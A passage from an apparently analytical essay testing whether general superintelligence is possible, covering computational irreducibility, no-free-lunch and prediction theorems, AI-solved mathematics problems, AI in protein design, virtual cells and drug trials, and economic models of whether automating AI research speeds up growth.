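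Mathematicians have proved that some other processes have no large shortcut. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that there are problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps but no program can solve in far fewer. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, a relative of Rule 30, can carry out any computation, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do so fairly efficiently. A method that could always jump far ahead in Rule 110 would therefore contradict the 1965 theorem. This argument rules out a method that works for every starting row, but Wolfram's prize is about one starting row, and a particular case can be easy even when the general case is hard.

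In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram answers his own question "inevitably and firmly no". Irreducibility rules out a superintelligence that can solve any conceivable problem, but a specialist would also have to run an irreducible process step by step. If there is nothing to know about a process except its rule, specialist knowledge doesn't help, and whoever has the most computers will get furthest. Irreducible processes therefore limit what any AI can do without favouring many AIs over one.

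### The no-free-lunch theorems

The claim that no general intelligence exists goes further than irreducibility. The best-known theorems in its favour are in David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered searching a finite set of options for one with a good score. Any two search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options.

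For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes they choose. Choosing the second box based on what the first contains doesn't help. If the first contains a prize, four arrangements remain possible, and each unopened box contains a prize in two of them.

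The theorem assumes that all arrangements count equally, that a method never examines the same option twice, and that methods are judged only by how many options they examine. The equal weighting matters most, because nearly every problem in the average then has no pattern. With 100 boxes there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, but fewer than 2⁸⁰ computer programs are shorter than 80 bits, so such programs could produce fewer than one arrangement in a million. The rest are close to pure noise, and no method could learn much about them from a sample.

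Real problems are not a fair sample of all possible problems. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that the theorem holds for a smaller set of problems only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Mountains don't meet this condition. A climber who knows the height of one spot can estimate the height a metre away, and shuffling the heights would destroy that connection. A general intelligence needs to do well only in worlds with some regularity, and the theorem does not rule out a method that does well in all of them.

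If the theorem counted against a general AI, it would also count against natural selection, which *The Anti-Singularity* treats as the nearest thing to a general problem-solver. Averaged over all possible problems, natural selection does no better than choosing at random. If it succeeds because the actual world has regularities, an AI could succeed for the same reason.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

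Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered complexity instead of averaging over all problems. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor masters a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

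Legg proved that a predictor able to master every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Run the predictor, and make the next number the opposite of its guess.
2. Repeat this for ever, so that the predictor is wrong every time.
3. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
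4. If the predictor masters everything up to complexity *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*, and the predictor can't be much simpler than that.

For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess the previous number in the sequence. It would be wrong at every step of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, although a child could predict that sequence.

This is an obstacle to a short, elegant formula for intelligence, and to that extent it supports the view that there is no deeper theory to find. Legg also showed that, for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of power that nobody can prove a given predictor exceeds. We might therefore have to find very powerful predictors by experiment.

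But Legg also proved that for every *n* there is a sufficiently powerful predictor whose complexity is not much greater than *n*. His theorem rules out a simple general predictor, and today's models are far from simple. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 trillion bits. Most of that complexity comes from the training data, and the program that trained the model can be short, as Sutton would hope.

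The theorem's other assumptions are also strong. One predictor must learn to predict every sequence up to the limit, including some that would take longer than the age of the universe to generate. The sequence that defeats a predictor contains a copy of it, and there is no reason to expect such a sequence in nature. But a rival with a copy of someone's AI might construct one, so the result may matter more for war and financial markets than for science.

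Neither theorem covers Rule 30. A one-line program generates its centre column, so the column is among the simplest sequences by Legg's measure, and the program predicts it perfectly. The only difficulty is the computing time, which Wolpert and Macready did not count.

### Shortcuts that AI found or ruled out

*The Anti-Singularity* appeared in May 2026. By early December, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, many of them in the field that the post uses as an example of a world without general methods. Several of the solved problems were about whether a shortcut exists.

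The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. It holds that the work needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. An OpenAI model refuted this in October with a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(*n* ÷ √log *n*), according to Aaronson (2026) in *Podcast about the Topic*. Three weeks earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had used an idea from an Anthropic model to refute two other assumptions, one about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and one about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

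| Problem | Common assumption or best earlier method | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | About *n*² steps | *n*^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | About *n*³ steps | *n*^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT | Exponential time | Less than exponential time |
| Fourier transform | *n* log *n* | About *n*√log *n* |
| Matrix multiplication | Best known exponent about 2.37 | Exactly 2.25 |
| Permanent of a matrix | No polynomial method | Proved |

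The shortcuts can be tiny. All else being equal, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. But researchers had treated these assumptions as safe because decades of effort had produced no counterexample. The belief that Rule 30 has no shortcut rests on the same kind of evidence, and far fewer people have looked for one.

In other cases AI proved that a shortcut doesn't exist. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix add up the same products of its entries, but in the determinant half of them have a minus sign. A 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion of these products (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). A standard method finds the determinant of a 100 × 100 matrix in under a million operations, because the signs let most of the work cancel. The best-known exact method for the permanent would need more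 than 10³¹. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI models proved VP ≠ VNP, meaning no method using addition and multiplication can find the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in the matrix's size.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October, is about how hard it is to find approximate answers. If 99% of a long list of simple equations can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Some experts had doubted the conjecture, so people's expectations about shortcuts were wrong in both directions, as they were with matrix multiplication, where many researchers had hoped for an exponent of 2.

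### New ideas or long searches?

If the proofs came from huge searches through known techniques, they would resemble the trial and error that *The Anti-Singularity* predicts. Proofs that introduced ideas useful in many areas would be better evidence of general understanding. Mathematicians have described examples of both kinds.

The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined comes closest to being a product of patient labour. It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, the mass gap, is much further off because nobody has left comparable work to build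 on. If AI solves that half soon, it will be harder to explain the result by extra labour.

In October, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, using many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it was new theory.

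The Unique Games proof did contain a new central idea, a way of encoding information that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz calls "Hadamard with a noise test". Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, but she at first found the proof bizarre and nearly unreadable, and she studied it for several weeks before she could explain this idea. She also identified smaller ingredients of independent interest, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

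The best evidence for a unifying idea comes from the late November results. Many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers that generalise matrices), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that a separate paper on this geometry supplied the basis for the matrix multiplication bound. Because the same geometry supports several major theorems, it is not a local trick that worked only once.

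A large search and a new idea can also go together. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no special training in mathematics told a model to try to resolve a hypothesis that had been open for more than 150 years. Over a day and a half the model tried 650 ideas and used 60 subordinate agents, according to RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*. People also try many ideas before one works, and that doesn't count against the idea. It matters more whether the idea makes other problems easier.

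We can tell little from a proof's length about which kind it is. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but Claude's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million, and Andrew Wiles's original argument was only about 130 pages. Much of the length of the formal versions comes from spelling out background that human readers take for granted. *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers* (1966), by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin, is only two sentences long. Euler's conjecture implied that no fifth power of a positive whole number is the sum of four others, but a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A counterexample like this can be short even if finding it took a very long search.

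Mathematicians also can't yet judge many of the proofs, because they don't understand them. Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler called most of the October papers long, technical and extremely difficult to read. An unreadable proof might contain a beautiful idea that is badly explained, or no central idea at all.

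### One model across many fields

The evidence that a single model can work across mathematics is stronger. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that they came from one model, mostly with one prompt, and included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list. They covered number theory, graph colouring, algebraic geometry, quantum physics and the theory of computation, and few mathematicians could follow current research in all of these fields.

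The October model was OpenAI's latest model rather than a special system for mathematics, and it might soon be available to ordinary customers. Aaronson contrasts it with the arrangement behind the Navier–Stokes result, in which 10,000 agents used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about six hours apart, using partly different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so the success does not seem to depend on one company's luck. If each field of mathematics needed its own specialised AI, neither company should have been able to prove this with a general model.

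People still contributed a good deal to some results. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the Riemann proof and steered the search towards particular approaches, although Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude far surpassed him by the end. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the argument they received. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than the October release of what a model can do alone.

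Mathematics is also only one part of intellectual work. Some new companies hope that a machine will master intelligence by mastering mathematical reasoning. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, compares this to the hopes of Enlightenment thinkers who put mathematics at the centre of all knowledge. The different fields of mathematics share a standard of proof, a written literature and a way to check answers by computer, so moving between them is a smaller step for a model than moving from mathematics to management.

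### Proving a theorem and predicting a process

A theorem can cover infinitely many cases without determining any one of them, because its proof needs only a feature that all the cases share. Predicting a single case may depend on every detail of that case. Jen's theorem about pairs of columns in Rule 30 holds for every row, but it doesn't give the colour of the centre cell in row one trillion. To find that colour, someone has to run the process or discover a shortcut.

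The models proved that VP ≠ VNP, for example, which is a fact about every possible method for calculating permanents, but the proof did not make them any better at calculating one. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because proving that no shortcut exists does not make the calculation any faster.

Mathematicians also choose problems that seem important and possible to answer, often because they suspect some hidden structure. They don't spend their careers computing the trillionth cell of a randomly chosen rule. The problems that AI has solved are therefore a biased sample, with more structure than most processes. Terence Tao said of one earlier AI solution that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", as Kucharski reports. That problem was open because of a human oversight, so its solution isn't evidence about processes that are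 inherently difficult.

The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that discrete mathematics has no general methods, but weak evidence about how much of the world consists of processes with no shortcut. Whether such processes are common or rare, an AI could prove every theorem people care about and still have to run the experiment to learn how a particular storm or cell will behave.

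### Measuring cost and transfer

The amount of computing used per new result, including failed attempts, would be a better indicator than the number of famous problems solved. OpenAI's model spent an average of three hours on each problem it solved in October, but it tried about 4,000 problems and solved about a tenth. If the failures took equally long, it spent about 32 hours per family of results. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If one in ten attempts succeeded there too, the cost per result would be nearer $20,000.

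Companies could register a list of problems in advance and publish how much computing they used on each one. Models will solve the easiest problems first, so each new list would need a similar mix of difficulty, perhaps judged by how long people had worked on the problems. A fall in the computing used per result would show that models were improving, but that could happen in either world, so the pattern across fields would be more revealing. In the singularity, computing per result should fall in nearly every field at once, while in the anti-singularity it should fall mainly in fields where developers had concentrated their training.

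Researchers could also measure whether methods carry over between fields. They could take two identical models that had never seen the paper on tensor geometry, give it to one of them, and set both the same problems in several fields. Suppose the model without the paper needs 40 hours for a problem in matrix multiplication and 40 for one in number theory, while the model with it needs 10 and 36. The method then cuts the time by 75% in a closely related field and by 10% in a distant one. If successive discoveries saved more and more time in distant fields, that would be evidence for the singularity. Lean would help because it records which earlier results each proof uses, so researchers could count how often proofs in one field use results from another.

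Testing irreducibility requires a sample of processes that nobody chose for their structure, which neither measure provides. Rule 30 belongs to a family of only 256 rules, but there are about four billion similar rules in which a cell depends on five cells instead of three. Researchers could pick a thousand of these at random, start each from a single black cell, and ask a model for a program that finds the centre cell of row *n*. They would run the programs for larger and larger *n* and record whether the work grew more slowly than *n*². Many rules produce trivial patterns, so researchers would look only at the apparently random ones and measure the share for which the model found a shortcut. If that share kept rising with each generation of models, much of what now looks irreducible would turn out to have a structure that people had missed. If it stayed near zero while the same models proved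 harder and harder theorems, Wolfram's view of these processes would look much stronger.

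## Biology and the number of experiments a result takes

Biologists usually have to find out what a drug does by giving it to cells, then animals and eventually patients. *The Anti-Singularity* gives biology as one of its two examples of fields where progress comes only through trial and error. If the world works that way, AI would run the trials faster. In the singularity, it should also need far fewer of them, because it would understand enough to predict most of the results. One possible indicator is therefore whether the number of laboratory experiments, candidate molecules or clinical trials needed for one success falls as AI improves.

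### Faster trials and fewer trials

How long a project takes depends on how many candidates it tests each week (its throughput) and how few it has to test for each success (its sample efficiency). Suppose two programmes each find a drug candidate in 50 weeks.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 5,000 | 500 |
| Tests per week | 100 | 10 |
| Time taken | 50 weeks | 50 weeks |
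| Time taken at ten tests a week | 500 weeks | 50 weeks |

Programme A has more robots and Programme B makes better guesses, but anyone who saw only the dates would think them equally good. If the tests moved from dishes of cells to live mice, and neither programme could run more than ten tests a week, the difference would show because Programme A would need almost ten years.

Simulated trials should not count as tests, because a simulation is useful only if the model already reflects how the real thing behaves. A million simulations followed by five laboratory tests should count as five. But the model learns from earlier experiments, so a fair count would spread those experiments across all the predictions they made possible and add this result's share.

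### Protein structure and design

The strongest evidence that AI can replace experiments comes from predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the backbone of the chain, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

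Protein folding once looked like a good candidate for computational irreducibility, because a protein chain could fold in an enormous number of ways. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without following the folding process. It was trained on about 170,000 structures determined by experiment, and Google DeepMind has since used it to predict more than 200 million. That is roughly one experiment for every 1,200 predictions. However, parts of many predictions are unreliable, and nobody has checked most of them.

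AlphaFold also compares each protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. These sequences are the results of natural selection, so a defender of the anti-singularity could say that AlphaFold reuses old trial and error rather than avoiding it. But people had the same sequences for years and learned much less from them.

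Later work extended these methods to new tasks. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Other researchers design proteins that don't exist in nature and measure how many of them work. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson and colleagues (2023) made 95 designs for each of five target proteins, and 19% of the designs attached to their target. They estimate that their earlier method's success rate was about a hundred times lower. By that estimate, the number of designs to test for each success fell from around 500 to around five.

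In protein design, a specialised network has already saved far more trials than one commenter on *The Anti-Singularity* expected a superintelligence to save. However, attaching to a target is only the first thing a drug has to do, and the method works better on some targets than on others. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, another design system, succeeded on seven of eight targets in 2024 but failed completely on the eighth, a protein involved in inflammation.

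These results count against the claim that problems in hard domains can be solved only by trial and error. They are weak evidence on whether general intelligence exists, because AlphaFold can't do anything outside its field.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

A cell is much more complicated than a single protein. *The Anti-Singularity* points out that nobody has reproduced even the simplest organism in a computer. Researchers who build "virtual cells" are attempting the more modest task of predicting how a cell's gene activity will change after a perturbation, in which someone turns one or two genes up or down. If a model could predict the results, researchers could skip most of the experiments.

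Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this problem. Five were foundation models, first trained on large collections of single-cell data. The main test data came from a leukaemia cell line in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

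They compared the models with a baseline that simply adds the two separate effects, on a logarithmic scale:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

If a gene's activity is normally 5, and rises to 6 after A and to 5.5 after B, the baseline predicts 6.5 after both. It never sees any data on pairs. The researchers measured the error across the 1,000 most active genes:

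error = √(sum over genes of (predicted − observed)²)

Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than simple addition.

This result is less favourable to the anti-singularity than it looks. If a cell's response depended mainly on interactions between genes, adding the separate effects of two genes should predict their combined effect badly. But only 5,035 of the 124,000 measurements, about 4%, differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. Most of the response was simple, and the models failed on the rest. None of them identified the surprising interactions better than a baseline that predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had turned up.

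Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data. Only a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line did. Experiments in one kind of cell can therefore reduce the work needed in another somewhat, but general knowledge of what cells look like added little. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

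### The argument over metrics

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction* drew a direct reply in October 2025, a preprint called *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. The preprint argues that common measures of error can barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. For instance, if the training average scores 0.95 on some scale and a near-perfect prediction scores 0.96, even a very good model can't show much of an advantage. The preprint compares 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using controls that ought to score well and controls that ought to score badly. On the metrics that separated the two, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes beat the additive baseline.

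Other researchers found the opposite problem, that a model can score well without having learned much. Many perturbations cause the same general response in a cell, and a model that predicts only this response will look accurate. *Systema*, a study of ten datasets published in August 2025, found that simple averages did about as well as established methods. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, subtracted the training average's score from each model's score. They also showed that some popular metrics give the same result when the predicted changes are shuffled among the genes, so those metrics can't measure whether a model picked the right genes.

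With the average subtracted, the best result came from a fairly simple statistical method in one of the three datasets. Among the 100 genes that responded most strongly to each perturbation, it correctly predicted a rise or fall for about two more genes than the average did (2.31, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 3.18). It had no detectable advantage in the other two datasets. The gain grew with the size of the training set, which suggests there is some structure to learn, but it would not let a biologist skip many experiments.

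The dispute continued through 2026. A July paper, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, reports results that favour the simple methods on four datasets, while a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is unsettled. Which outcome a model predicts may matter as much as which metric is used to score it. In a talk, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2025) suggested predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted. A model might predict these well enough to reduce the number of experiments needed, even if it were poor at predicting thousands of separate genes.

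### Virtual cells in 2026

The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation in California, runs an annual contest for virtual cells. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model in the first contest did worse than the baseline on average error, and the winners combined deep learning with classical statistics. The second contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data, according to the institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). This task is closer to what biologists need, because many kinds of human cell are difficult or impossible to experiment on.

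DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, using its own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers with no laboratory or foundation model came second with 0.3348 by carefully combining 222 public datasets. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still used earlier experiments to correct the model's output.

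The best models mostly predicted the responses that different kinds of cell share. When researchers turned down the same gene in different kinds of cell, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the responses predicted by the top ten models in the validation round had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation significantly changed a few dozen genes, whereas Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. David Burke, one of the institute's advisers, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another kind of cell. Biologists therefore still have to do the experiment to learn what is peculiar to one kind of cell.

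Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result soon afterwards, in December 2026. Its announcement, *CellGemma*, describes a model of the same name, built from a small general language model and trained on 564 million cell states. It was the only model in the company's study to beat the average response on all 32 tests. It recovered about 49% of the signal recoverable from the data, compared with 33% for the average, according to *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026).

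The company and its academic partners then used the model to choose experiments. They wanted a drug that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and attack them. They ran more than a million simulations covering 15,000 drugs and nearly 20,000 genes, then tested five compounds in the laboratory. Several raised GPNMB levels. The best did so in all three cancer cell lines and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells in two of them.

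Five tests is very few, but nobody reported how many an expert would have needed without the model. If one drug in a thousand has this effect, five chosen at random would include a success only 0.5% of the time, so the model helped enormously. If an expert could have made a shortlist in which one drug in three worked, the model saved very few tests. Running the same tests on compounds chosen by experts would have settled this.

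Poor measurements may also explain some of the weak results. In November 2026, Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds models of cells, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level. The study found that models' performance falls in a regular way as measurements become noisier, and that many current techniques detect fewer than half the RNA molecules in a cell. If noise is the main limit, better instruments should make the same models much more accurate. The anti-singularity's account of biology will look more plausible if models still predict interactions poorly with clean data.

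### Drugs in clinical trials

A failed trial in patients costs more than a failed experiment in a dish. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. According to Arc Institute, about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the results for drugs from companies that specialise in AI. The trade association BIO had earlier calculated success rates from thousands of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

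| | AI-discovered drugs | 95% interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | No results | | 58% |

The Phase 1 result is impressive, but the Phase 2 result is not, because at least four of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time even if AI had made no difference. This pattern fits the evidence from proteins and cells. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but success in Phase 2 also requires knowing which biological process causes a disease.

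At historical success rates, about 13 drugs have to enter trials for each one that reaches patients, including the final step of regulatory approval. If we use the AI rates for the first two phases and the historical rates for the rest, the number falls to between five and six, which would be a large gain in sample efficiency. But the interval for the Phase 2 rate alone is wide enough to put the number anywhere from three to 18, so we can't yet conclude from trials that AI has reduced it at all.

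The samples may not be comparable either. New companies have a reason to start with well-understood targets, where any drug is more likely to succeed, and some of the AI drugs were repurposed existing medicines. BIO counts a drug as successful only if it moves on to the next phase, so its failures include drugs that a company dropped for lack of money. Counting only trial results would give higher historical success rates.

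A company can also test fewer molecules without getting a better drug. Exscientia, a British company, said in 2020 that it had found a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder after making about 350 compounds, compared with an industry average of around 2,500. Its partner dropped the drug after Phase 1, so making 86% fewer compounds did not reduce the number of experiments per approved drug.

### Rentosertib

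The most advanced test of AI in drug discovery is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The company says it usually makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme before choosing a candidate.

Insilico took about 18 months to find this drug and announced it in early 2021. Tests in people began later that year. A Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The groups had only 18 and 17 patients respectively, and the 95% intervals for their averages overlapped. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four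 more years if all goes well.

Rentosertib will therefore have spent eight or nine years in trials, about six times as long as Insilico took to design it. Even an AI that could design a drug in a day would shorten the whole process by less than a fifth. Because trials take so long, a success in 2030 would show what AI could do in about 2020, and the drugs that today's models design may not have Phase 3 results until the mid-2030s.

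A single success would also be weak evidence. Drugs that reach Phase 3 have historically had a 58% chance of passing it. If much better AI raised this to 75%, someone who was 50% confident that AI had made such a difference would become only 56% confident after rentosertib passed.

### Why slow trials fit both worlds

Some of the delay would remain no matter how intelligent AI became. Pulmonary fibrosis gets worse over months and years, so researchers have to wait to see whether a drug slows it. Phase 3 trials for the disease usually treat patients for a year. Regulators also require records of side effects in many patients, which adds to the kind of delay Yudkowsky described for vaccines.

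The number of patients depends partly on how good the drug is. A common rule of thumb for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

patients per group = 16 × (spread between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

If patients' results typically vary by 200 millilitres and the drug adds 50, each group in the trial needs 256 people. If the drug adds 100 millilitres, each group needs only 64. A superintelligence that designed much more effective drugs could therefore show that they worked with much smaller trials, though regulators might still want larger trials to check safety.

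Suppose someone thinks new drugs will still spend most of a decade in trials in 2035 with 95% probability in the anti-singularity and 85% in the singularity. If this happened, their belief in the anti-singularity would rise from 50% to only 53%. Rapid approvals would be stronger evidence, but against the anti-singularity, and a change in the law could also cause them.

The number of experiments before trials begin is a better indicator, because regulation affects it less and the results arrive within months. Companies could register each search in advance, then report every compound they made and every test they ran, including those from failed searches. For each new generation of models, one team could choose compounds with the model's help and another without it, using the same targets and equipment. The number of tests per success would then measure sample efficiency, regardless of how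 many robots either team had.

The choice of targets matters most. AlphaFold had a huge archive of structures to learn from, and the best virtual cells depend on earlier experiments with the same genes. In the anti-singularity, models could need a hundred times fewer experiments wherever people have already done this much work, but most of that reduction should disappear for tissues and diseases with few earlier experiments. In the singularity, each new generation of models should need fewer experiments for those tissues and diseases too.

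## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

A neural network that designs proteins can save biologists hundreds of experiments, but it can't design a better neural network. The singularity requires AI to take over the work of improving AI, because only then would each improvement speed up the next. As long as the improvements come from people, AI can advance no faster than they can think of ideas and test them, however general the models are.

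AI research depends on experiments, as biology does. Researchers try a new training method on a small model and often find that it doesn't help a large one. But a trial takes hours or weeks instead of years, and AI can run most of it on a computer, so if self-improvement is possible anywhere, it should appear first in AI research.

### When growth speeds up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard economic model of innovation. *A* is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and *E* is the amount of research effort:

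improvement in *A* per year = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

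growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if *r* = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software doubles each time effort doubles. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for recent software progress.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
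|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 26 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 91 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even the feedback loop that slows down over time reaches that level in less than eight years, without any new chips.

The value of *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 and 0.32. Its *r* is 1.25, not far below Chan and colleagues' 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take more than six years if the first doubling took the same time. The higher figures are hard to believe, because a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress.

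If *r* stayed above 1 for ever, the formula would produce infinite progress by a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If every generation took three months, about the length of a large training run today, and was ten times as good as the last, AI would become 10,000 times better in a year but never infinitely better. Ord also points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since better efficiency provides more AI researchers but not the cleverer ones that the singularity needs.

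### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the effort that went into it. Both are hard to measure. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data on the chess program Stockfish, for which they found an *r* of about 0.83. They warned that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably gives much too high a figure for chess.

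In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields extended well below 1. They then tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing.

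| Estimate | *r* |
|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 |
| *GATE*, from Erdil and colleagues' results for several kinds of software | About 1.25 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
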